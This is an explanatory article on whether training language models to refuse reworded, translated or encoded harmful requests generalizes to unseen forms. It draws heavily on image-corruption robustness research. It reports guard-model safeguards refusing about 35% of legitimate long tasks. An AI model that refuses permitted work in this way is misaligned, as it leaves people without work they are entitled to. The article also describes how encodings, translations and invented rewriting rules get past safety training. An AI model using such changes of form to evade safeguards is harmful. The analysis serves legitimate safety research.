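# Does training on reworded, translated and encoded requests make a language model safe against changes of form it has not seen?

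## What would it mean for a model to generalize beyond the transformations it was trained on?

In machine learning, data augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples to the training data and keeping the original labels. In image recognition, a developer might blur or darken a photograph of a dog and still label it "dog". Researchers have applied this technique to the safety of large language models. They reword, translate or encode harmful requests and train the model to decline those versions as well.

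Image classifiers trained on distorted pictures often become more robust to those distortions and similar ones, but gain much less against dissimilar ones. Language models trained to refuse harmful requests in several forms might likewise improve mainly on similar forms. The training might also carry over to dissimilar forms, since a language model can already match a French sentence to an English one with the same meaning. People use "generalize" for results of very different strength, so the word needs a fixed definition before any experiment can settle this.

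### Augmentation and invariance

The photograph of the dog still shows a dog if it is blurred, speckled with noise or covered with a layer of fog. Blur, noise, fog and compression are examples of common corruptions, the everyday distortions that pictures pick up from cameras, weather and file formats.

Someone could reword the question "What time does the library close on Sunday?" as "When does the library shut on Sundays?", translate it into French as "À quelle heure la bibliothèque ferme-t-elle le dimanche ?", or send it in Morse code. The right answer is the same in each case.

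Each of these changes is a surface transformation. It alters the form of an input but keeps the meaning, so the right response stays the same. A developer can easily change the meaning by accident. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so keeping the old label teaches the classifier a mistake. The meaning of text is even easier to change. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, covers simple text edits, such as swapping in synonyms and deleting words at random, and reports that applying them naively to large language models often makes the models worse.

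In symbols, let x be an input, y the right response and t a transformation. Augmentation adds the pair (t(x), y) to a dataset that already holds (x, y). The goal is invariance, which means that the model f gives the same output before and after the transformation:

f(t(x)) = f(x)

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) describes augmentation as "teaching invariance to the model", but invariance holds or fails for a particular transformation t. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) defines invariance with respect to a specific set of transformations, so the claim that a model "is invariant" means little unless it specifies the set.

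Strict equality is too strict a requirement for a chatbot, since a French answer to the library question can be as good as the English one while sharing almost no words with it. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) instead convert replies back into a common form and compare two scores. One measures how well the model does its task, and the other how often it responds unsafely. Ideally, each score is about the same for x and t(x). Some developers pursue this match directly through consistency training, which trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain one.

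A model can be almost invariant to changes of form and still be unsafe. Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, responded unsafely to 80.3% of harmful prompts in plain English and to 78.0% of the same prompts after transformation.

### Safety fine-tuning and its scores

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. Each training example pairs a request with the reply the developer wants. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides such a reply into a short, often formulaic refusal statement and a rationale that explains it. An augmented safety dataset also pairs altered versions of the request with the same kind of reply.

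Researchers mostly score the result by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. This rate depends on how many tries the tester allows. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a common version of the score that counts a request as a success if any one of K tries works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the same model, a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries.

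A model that declined every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, so testers also measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported both measures for Claude Fable 5.1, using prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of a conversation), 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests did not facilitate the harm, and it declined none of the harmless requests. With the system prompt from the claude.ai website, the first figure rose to 99.53%, and the model declined 0.34% of the harmless requests.

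Those tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic runs in production. Many deployed systems include a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs for harm, and guard models also block some harmless requests. Anthropic reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5, again without a system prompt, declined 0.01% of harmless requests. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of them after its safeguards flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. The two tests use quite different tasks, so the gap between the rates is only suggestive. Still, a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was tested alone or with a guard model.

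### New content, new variants and new families

A transformation family is a group of transformations built on the same principle, such as blurs, translations or letter substitutions. A held-out transformation is one researchers use in testing but not in training. Good results on a held-out transformation are stronger evidence of generalization if its whole family was kept out of training.

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on pictures with one kind of blur, and trains a language model to decline a thousand harmful requests in French. Here are three ways to test what each has learned:

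| Test | What the tester changes | For the classifier | For the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | The examples only | Unseen photographs with the same blur | Unseen harmful requests in French |
| New variant | The transformation, within its family | A different kind of blur | Harmful requests in Swahili |
| New family | The principle behind the transformation | Fog | Harmful requests in Morse code |

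Machine learning developers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. This tests only new content, because the set-aside data has gone through the same transformations as the training data. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the model's refusals generalize to requests it has never seen, even if the model still answers those requests when they are written in Morse code. A reader who sees only the claim that the model generalizes can't tell whether the developer tested it on new content or on a new family of transformations.

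Tests lower in the table may not be harder for a model than those above them, because people define the families of transformations and a model may not generalize along the same lines. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decline encoded requests. Attacks then succeeded 1–8% of the time with the encoding it had trained on, 23–75% with encodings built differently, and 75–98% with slight variants of one trained encoding. Experimenters therefore have to run both the new-variant test and the new-family test, since they cannot infer the result of one from the other.

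### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio measures how well a defence generalizes, which makes experiments easier to compare. It is the improvement on held-out or dissimilar transformations divided by the improvement on trained or similar ones.

In an invented example, a model gives harmful answers to 60% of harmful requests in form A and 60% in form B. After the developer trains it on form A only, the rates are 5% for form A and 45% for form B. The improvement is 55 points on form A and 15 points on form B. The ratio of the second improvement to the first is 15/55, or 0.27, so roughly a quarter of the protection carried over to form B. A ratio of 1 would mean that all of it carried over, a ratio of 0 that none did, and a negative ratio that training on form A made the model worse on form B.

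The ratio is convenient but easy to misread. If form B in the example instead started at 20% and fell to 5%, the ratio would still be 15/55, or 0.27, but the two forms would end up equally safe. The four underlying rates therefore have to appear next to the ratio.

The transfer ratio depends heavily on the number of tries allowed per request. Suppose the original example allowed ten tries, that the tries were independent and that every request was equally hard. Training would then lower the attack success rate from nearly 100% to about 40% on form A, and from nearly 100% to 99.7% on form B. The ratio would drop from 0.27 to about 0.004, for the same model with the same training. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparing rates that are not comparable. A transfer ratio combines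 four such rates, and it is meaningful only if all four come from the same requests, the same number of tries and the same way of judging the answers.

A model can also achieve a high ratio by refusing anything unfamiliar. If training on form A teaches it to decline any request that looks odd, the share of harmful requests it answers in form B might also fall from 60% to 5%, giving a perfect ratio of 1. But the model will also refuse the library question in Morse code. Sending harmless requests in the held-out form and counting the refusals would reveal this problem. Changes of form can cause such refusals even without extra training. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which changing only the form flipped 6–18% of harmless prompts from answered to refused.

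A model cannot read some forms at all. Its attack success rate on such a form is 0% both before and after training, so it has no room to improve and the ratio is 0, as if the defence had failed to transfer. Li and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave no unsafe responses because it could not read the prompts. They rewrote prompts with an artificial but reversible rule that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini could not at first follow. It got 0% of the rewritten questions right on three standard benchmarks and gave unsafe responses to 0% of the rewritten harmful prompts. After fine-tuning had taught it the form, it got between 53% and 90% of the benchmark questions right and responded unsafely to 74.3% of the harmful prompts, compared with 13.3% in plain English.

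Some of that jump may come from the fine-tuning data, about a tenth of which was harmful examples in the new form. But the data cannot explain all of it, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash learned the form from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, and its rate of unsafe responses still rose from 2.3% to 43.0%.

A model's partial failure to understand a form is harder to spot than a complete failure. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests together with a web page to retrieve. They audited 200 answers that a judge had marked as non-harmful, all from four small models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% were excuses about the language or answers too muddled to use. An automated judge did this sorting and no human checked its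 labels, so the exact split is uncertain. In the larger models, real refusals made up most of the non-harmful answers in every language, which suggests that the problem mainly affects models that understand the form poorly. For those models, a low attack success rate on a held-out form is poor evidence of safety, and the rate could rise in a successor that understands the form better.

### Mismatched generalization

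Why would a model be able to read a form in which it does not refuse? The standard explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long since superseded. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. Along the way it picks up many languages, notations and encodings. Safety training comes later and uses a smaller and much less varied set of examples. That leaves a region of inputs that the model can read and act on, and in which it has never practised declining. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalization. (They also described a second problem, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. Adding transformed copies does not obviously address that one.)

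In 2023 this was a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so they inferred the gap from the fact that models followed harmful requests in unusual forms but declined the same requests in plain English. Li and colleagues came closer to a direct test by inventing a form themselves and controlling when each model learned it. As Llama3-8B, a small open model, trained on the new form, its scores on rewritten questions climbed towards its scores on plain ones. Its rate of unsafe responses stayed low in plain English but rose sharply in the new form, so the model had learned to read the form without extending its refusals to it.

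If the explanation is right, making models more capable will not fix the problem by itself, because a model that can read more forms of request can also read more forms that its safety training may not cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity.

A developer cannot train on every form a request might take, because users can always invent new transformations. Even twenty transformations, applied singly or in sequences of two or three without repetition, give 20 + 380 + 6,840 = 7,240 forms. If the list of forms were short and closed, such as seven languages, a developer could reach parity by training on all of them, and only the new-content test would matter.

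The person making the harmful request also chooses its form, so a model's safety on its worst form matters more than its average safety. *aiXamine* (2026) evaluated many models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, and found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories. Those categories include tricks other than changes of form, and the models' training data is unknown, so the figure is weak evidence about augmentation in particular. It does show that a model's resistance to one category of jailbreak poorly predicts its resistance to another. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers directly target the failure of safety to carry over between inputs with the same meaning, which they argue is more tractable than defending against every possible attack.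 A defence built on transformed copies would have to show progress on that target in the new-family test.

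## Do image classifiers trained on distorted pictures resist new distortions?

Computer vision researchers have run new-variant and new-family tests many times, because a program can easily distort a picture without changing its correct label. Their results are the main reason to suspect that safety training on altered requests gives only narrow protection, though overall they are less discouraging than the best-known experiment suggests.

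### Training on one distortion at a time

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with neural networks on pictures distorted in twelve ways, including blur, rotation, low contrast and added noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs roughly matched people when only the colours changed. The networks did worse than people on the other distortions, slightly for low contrast and by more for blur, rotation and noise.

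Geirhos and colleagues then trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, on the distorted pictures. Each network learned from scratch on a single kind of distortion, and on that distortion it beat people by a large margin. So the earlier failures did not happen because the network was too weak for the task or because the pictures had lost too much information.

The training helped slightly on a few new distortions and did harm on others. The starkest failure was between uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on the other.

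Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks learn a more general skill when trained on several distortions instead of one. They trained networks on every distortion in the set except one of the two types of noise. These networks reached high accuracy on all eight distortions they had trained on, but only 11–14% on the noise left out, even though the other noise was among the eight. A network trained directly on the missing noise scored above 70%. If a network with no noise training scores at chance (about 6%), training on the eight other distortions raised accuracy by at most about 8 points, roughly an eighth of the gain of at least 64 points from direct training.

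Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise paired with one other distortion, and these networks improved on a few distortions that were not in their training data. But they had trained for twice as long as the single-distortion networks, and the researchers suspected that the extra training explained most of the gain.

### ImageNet-C and a stronger result for noise

Most later work uses a common benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and named it ImageNet-C. It has 15 common corruptions in four groups:

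- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test pictures. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model against AlexNet, an older network. For a corruption c:

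corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates on c over the five severities) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

The model's overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so by this measure it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Many later papers report plain accuracy or error instead, as the figures below do.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, since doing so would make a model look more robust than it is. They had reason to worry that a model would learn to handle only the distortions it was trained on. In an earlier experiment they cite, fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough for a model to handle other blurs, and fine-tuning on several blurs could slightly lower performance. But they allowed training on other distortions, including uniform noise, which closely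 resembles the noises in the test.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much more encouraging result on this benchmark. They further trained a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise (random changes that follow a bell curve) to half the pictures in each batch. Accuracy on the 12 corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Training on this one simple distortion helped with blur, frost and compression, and it worked better than almost all the more elaborate methods of the time.

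The gains were very uneven, though. Average accuracy rose by 31 points on the three noise corruptions, from about 27% to 58%, and by 4.8 points on the other twelve, so the transfer ratio was about 0.15. Among those twelve, accuracy rose by about 11 points on glass blur, 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression. It did not change on brightness or contrast, and it fell by about 2 points on fog.

The three noises make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about three fifths of the rise in the overall score, from 39.2% to 49.4%. The same network would have looked better still on a benchmark with more noises. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes the general point that an estimate of robustness depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. It describes two corruptions as overlapping when networks that resist one tend to resist the other.

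Training on noise improved accuracy on other corruptions less when the strength of the noise matched the test more closely. The best results on other corruptions came from noise of one fixed strength. When Rusak and colleagues instead drew the strength from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise, accuracy rose to about 65% on the noise corruptions but was only 45.2% on the other twelve. The transfer ratio halved, to about 0.08.

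This result contrasts with the near-total failure in 2018. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, so going from Gaussian to impulse noise is close to the transfer that Geirhos and colleagues looked for and did not find. Here the transfer was almost complete, with the network reaching 57% on impulse noise and 58% on Gaussian. Differences in training may explain the contrast. Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments used far stronger noise. Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network, which gave them better results than starting from scratch, and kept half of every batch clean.

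The clean pictures may themselves matter. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that every augmentation method that sometimes produced pictures close to the originals beat ordinary training in overall robustness, while a style-transfer method that never produced such pictures did not. The 2018 and 2020 experiments differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which one mattered. The comparison does show that the chance-level scores of 2018 don't hold for noise in general.

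Training on one kind of change can also make a classifier much worse at handling another. Rusak and colleagues tested a network that another group had trained on adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes computed to fool a classifier. Its accuracy on foggy images was 4.6%, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary network of the same depth.

Rusak and colleagues also trained a small second network to generate noise that would fool the classifier, and trained the classifier on that noise. The classifier reached 36% accuracy on snow when the noise changed each pixel independently, and 39% when neighbouring pixels could change together. They attribute the improvement to noise patterns that resemble snowflakes, which hints that the outcome depends on how closely the training noise resembles the new distortion.

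### Measuring how alike two transformations are

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, introduced a way to measure how closely the distortions used in training resemble those used in testing. In a small initial demonstration on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, they trained several classifiers, each with one type of image edit, and tested them all on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The classifiers trained on geometric edits, such as shifting the picture sideways, did much better than a standard classifier, while those trained on colour edits did no better than the standard one.

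This happened because the training recipe overlaid several edited copies of a picture, and overlaid copies that have been shifted look like a blur. The recipe complied with the rule against training on test corruptions but still trained the classifier on something very like one.

To detect such likenesses automatically, Mintun and colleagues used an ordinary trained classifier as a measuring instrument. Let h(x) be the output of its last hidden layer, a list of numbers that summarises the picture x. A transformation t changes that summary, and the average change over a sample of pictures gives t a position in the space of summaries:

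φ(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Two transformations are alike if their positions are close together, however different the code that produces them.

An augmentation scheme usually generates many different transformations, and a corruption also varies from picture to picture. So the comparison is between two clouds of points. Mintun and colleagues take the centre of the corruption's cloud and find the training transformation that comes nearest to it. They call the result the minimal sample distance:

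MSD = minimum over a in A of ‖φ(a) − c̄‖

Here A is a large sample of transformations from the augmentation scheme, c̄ is the average position of the corruption, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance.

Measuring the distance between the two averages, instead of the distance to the nearest sample, gives the wrong answer for varied schemes. Suppose the positions lie on a line, with the corruption at 10. A scheme that always lands at 7 has an average 3 away from the corruption. A scheme that lands at −10, 0 and 10 equally often has an average of 0, which is 10 away, yet a third of its samples hit the corruption exactly. The second scheme gives a classifier direct practice on the corruption, and its nearest-sample distance is 0, compared with 3 for the first.

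A classifier needs some training examples that resemble the test corruption, but adding more of them helps little. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the average training corruption and the average test corruption grew steadily. But the error and the minimal sample distance, which is measured to the closest training example, stayed low until the share was almost zero.

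The main experiment used nine standard image edits, five geometric and four of colour. Including or leaving out each edit gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes. The researchers trained a classifier on each scheme and measured its error on a CIFAR-10 version of the 15 corruptions. For each corruption, they ranked the schemes by minimal sample distance and by error, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

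The correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies so much between ordinary pictures that their measure represents it poorly. The correlation for fog was 0.68, but distance did not predict the fog error of AutoAugment, a published augmentation method that they compared with the 512 schemes. The results were much the same when they measured distance with a different network.

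The number of edits in a scheme could explain the correlation across the 512 schemes. A scheme with more edits tends to come closer to any given corruption, and it might also produce a more robust classifier for some unrelated reason. A further experiment by Mintun and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They took 100,000 transformations from AugMix, a published scheme that chains and overlays common edits, and trained classifiers on equal-sized selections of the transformations nearest to the test corruptions, the farthest, or a random set. Compared with ordinary AugMix training, the farthest transformations lowered accuracy by about 5 points and the nearest raised it by about 1 point. Around 100 of the nearest were enough to beat the full scheme, which would normally generate about 5 million transformations. Because every selection came from the same scheme, similarity to the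 test corruptions seems to explain much of the difference in accuracy.

Some of the benefit may be rather shallow. In another variant, the altered pictures were used only to update the running statistics with which a network rescales its internal signals, not to train the network. Distance still correlated strongly with error, though less than after full training.

### A test on deliberately dissimilar corruptions

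A method could score well on ImageNet-C because its edits happen to resemble the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄, to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the picture, and kept the 10 farthest from ImageNet-C in their space of summaries. They adjusted the severities so that a standard classifier would do equally well on both benchmarks, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

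They then tested seven augmentation methods. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of a picture. Stylized-ImageNet repaints pictures in other visual styles. ANT is the invented noise from Rusak and colleagues, in the version where neighbouring pixels change together. DeepAugment alters a picture's representation inside another network, and AutoAugment uses combinations of edits that an automated search found to lower the error on clean pictures. The transfer ratios in the last column follow from the error rates:

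| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar set | Improvement on each (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 | 0.13 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 and 1.9 | 0.33 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 and 3.8 | 0.41 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 | 0.55 |
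| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 and 6.7 | 0.58 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 | 0.60 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 | 0.65 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar set AugMix keeps about 60% of its improvement and Patch Gaussian about 13%. The 13% is rough, because it reflects an improvement of 1.1 points, which is not much larger than the variation between training runs. Methods with more varied edits tend to transfer better. This fits the measure, because a wider range of training transformations is more likely to include one close to an unfamiliar corruption.

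On the CIFAR-10 versions of the two benchmarks, the ratios are higher but the order is the same: 0.33 for Patch Gaussian, 0.70 for AugMix and 0.80 for AutoAugment. Patch Gaussian also raised the CIFAR-10 error on transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that leaves coloured fringes around objects, from 42.9% with standard training to 59.5%.

Mintun and colleagues also checked whether the new corruptions were simply harder. They had arranged for the standard classifier to do equally well on both sets, but corruptions that are equally hard for a weak classifier might not be equally hard for a strong one. So they tested five stronger models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Some use a different architecture, and some learned from far more pictures. Three made fewer errors on the dissimilar set than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. One differed by no more than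 0.1 points, and one did 1.1 points worse. The models trained with the seven augmentation methods all did worse on the dissimilar set, by 0.7 to 7.3 points.

The same calculation, with the standard ResNet-50 as the starting point, shows that these five models' advantage carried over to the dissimilar set at ratios of 0.92 or higher. The comparison is loose because the models differ from ResNet-50 in several ways at once, but it makes the new test set an unlikely cause of the low ratios in the table.

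Similarity between the training pictures and the test corruptions does not fully explain the results. Training on Stylized-ImageNet produced two thirds less improvement on the dissimilar set, although its repainted pictures do not obviously resemble any of the 15 original corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly helps against fine-grained distortions, which are rarer in the dissimilar set.

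The averages also depend heavily on the choice of corruptions. Almost half of AugMix's improvement on the dissimilar set came from a single corruption, blue noise sample, on which error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues concede that this corruption is conceptually close to impulse noise, and that their measure may have wrongly placed it far away. When they left out two of the ten corruptions, blue noise sample and a checkerboard pattern, error was 57.4% for standard training, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. AugMix's transfer ratio then drops to about 0.35, and AutoAugment's, which had been the highest, drops from 0.65 to about 0.03. A transfer ratio therefore depends on the particular set of held-out transformations as well as on the method.

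Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend splitting transformations as researchers split ordinary data, with one set for training, another for tuning and a third, dissimilar set for the final test. This advice has become more important as scores on the older benchmarks have risen. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.54% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of the original 15 corruptions in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. That leaves little room on that benchmark to distinguish a generally robust classifier from one whose training resembled the test.

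### Likeness and room to improve

A recent experiment on three-dimensional scans adds a second condition. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027) trained ten network architectures on point clouds, the sets of points that laser scanners and depth cameras record from an object's surface. They trained each architecture with and without an extra push towards invariance, then tested the 20 resulting models on 15 types of corruption that another group had designed.

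The extra push is a counterpart of consistency training. For each scan x, the network also receives a rotated copy, a noisy copy and a copy with part of the surface hidden. Training then minimises:

classification error + 0.5 × sum over the three copies of [1 − cos(z(x), z(copy))]

Here z is the vector the network uses internally to summarise a scan. The added term is zero when the vectors for all the copies point in the same direction as the original's, because each cosine is then 1.

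Chowdhury and colleagues also trained each architecture on the same kinds of altered scans without the added term, which is plain augmentation. The table gives average changes over the ten architectures for eight of the 15 corruptions:

| Corruption | Resembles a training change? | Accuracy before | Change with invariance term (points) | Change with augmentation only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
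| Lidar (partial scan) | Yes | 36.4% | +13.4 | +17.0 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 43.4% | +10.5 | +12.3 |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Cutout (missing pieces) | Yes | 88.1% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Rotation | Yes | 82.0% | −1.3 | −5.4 |
| Added background points | No | 29.9% | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Impulse noise | No | 69.6% | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Shear | No | 79.4% | −1.1 | −5.6 |

The large gains were on lidar and occlusion. Both remove part of the surface, as one of the training changes did, and the networks had handled both badly before. Cutout also removes part of the surface, but the networks already handled it well and gained almost nothing. Added background points left the most room to improve of all 15 corruption types, but they resembled nothing in training, and accuracy on them fell slightly. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a corruption improves only if the corruption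 resembles a training change and the network has room to improve on it.

One half of this rule rests mostly on a single case, because among the corruptions unlike anything in training, they count only added background points as having had real room to improve. Impulse noise also fits the rule poorly, since it gained 5.8 points even though they class it as unlike the training changes and without much room to improve. Treating impulse noise as similar to the Gaussian noise used in training, and 69.6% as leaving plenty of room, would save the rule, but it would also mean changing the categories after seeing the result. A measured distance like Mintun and colleagues' is meant to avoid that problem. The impulse noise gain was also uneven, with only six of the ten architectures improving, whereas all ten improved on lidar and occlusion under the invariance term.

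Augmentation alone produced the gains on lidar and occlusion, but average accuracy over all 15 corruptions stayed at 72.1%. With the invariance term, it rose to 74.0%. Chowdhury and colleagues classed five of the corruptions as related to the training changes and ten as unrelated. Augmentation alone raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points on the related corruptions and lowered it by 2.5 on the unrelated ones, a transfer ratio of about −0.5. With the invariance term, the average gains were 4.8 points on related corruptions and 0.4 on unrelated ones, a ratio of about 0.08. The term therefore mostly prevented losses on unrelated corruptions and did little to extend the gains to them. Each augmentation-only network was trained only once, so the exact figures could change if the training were repeated.

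Image classifiers trained on distorted pictures partly resist some new distortions, and the protection is stronger when the new distortion is more similar to those in training. Training on one kind of noise can protect almost completely against another, but training can give no protection, or even make the classifier worse, when nothing in it resembles the new distortion. The categories people sort distortions into are an unreliable guide to this similarity. ImageNet-C groups frosted-glass blur with the blurs, yet for the published augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues examined, it behaved more like a noise, probably because it shuffles pixels at random. A researcher who held out "all the blurs" to test a noise-trained classifier would therefore have included a distortion that was, in effect, already covered in training.

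## Do broader augmentation and more data remove the limit in vision?

If training protects a classifier mainly against distortions like those in its training pictures, a developer could try to include most distortions in training. The developer could alter the training pictures in much more varied ways, or train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which already contain blur, fog, bad compression and many other distortions.

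### How AugMix and DeepAugment vary the pictures

AugMix and DeepAugment kept 55–60% of their improvement on deliberately dissimilar corruptions, far more than a narrow method such as Patch Gaussian. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built their method from simple edits, such as rotating a picture, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels. For each training picture, the program:

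1. picks one to three edits at random, gives them random strengths and applies them one after another
2. does this three times, which gives three edited versions
3. averages the three versions with random weights
4. averages the result with the original picture, again with a random weight

A long chain of edits can make a picture unrecognisable, so its label no longer fits. Averaging the results of several short chains with the original picture keeps the object visible and still produces a huge variety of pictures.

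The program makes two such mixtures of each picture. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the categories for the original and the two mixtures, and let M be the average of the three. Training then minimises:

classification error on the original + λ × ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets how much the second term counts. That term is zero only if the classifier gives the same probabilities for all three pictures. Training uses the label only for the original picture, so the full method is a form of consistency training as well as augmentation.

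Most of the benefit comes from variety. On the CIFAR-10 version of the 15 common corruptions, one network had an error rate of 26.9% after standard training. Random chains of edits reduced it to 17.0%, which is nearly two thirds of the total improvement. Averaging the chains then reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes each picture through a second network that normally reproduces its input, for example by compressing and restoring it. DeepAugment randomly disturbs this network's weights and internal signals, so the output usually still shows the object, but with strange colours, smears or textures. Because nobody has to specify each distortion, the results can include some that a programmer would not have thought of.

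Variety helps because a few training examples close to a corruption can be enough, which Mintun and colleagues attribute to networks memorising rare examples. If only one in 50,000 transformations came close to a given corruption, the 5 million in a normal AugMix run would include about 100 close examples, and about 100 were enough in their experiment. An augmentation scheme that only adds noise would produce millions of examples close to other noises but perhaps none close to a blur. Making more pictures with a scheme does not help if it can never produce one close to the corruption.

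Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix any edits that overlapped with the test, including changes of contrast and brightness. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture still resembles motion blur, however, and Mintun and colleagues point out that solarizing, one of the remaining edits, inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the corruption error (which is relative to AlexNet) by 18 points on motion blur, compared with 8 on fog and 7 on brightness. The largest fall, 21 points, was on contrast, perhaps because averaging misaligned pictures tends to flatten contrast.

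### From synthetic distortions to natural changes

All these tests use distortions made by a program. A classifier in use also receives pictures that differ from its training data for ordinary reasons, such as a new photographer, an odd viewpoint or a drawing in place of a photograph. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic distortions carries over to these natural shifts.

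They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. They therefore fitted a curve through 78 standard models to predict shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and defined:

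effective robustness = actual accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

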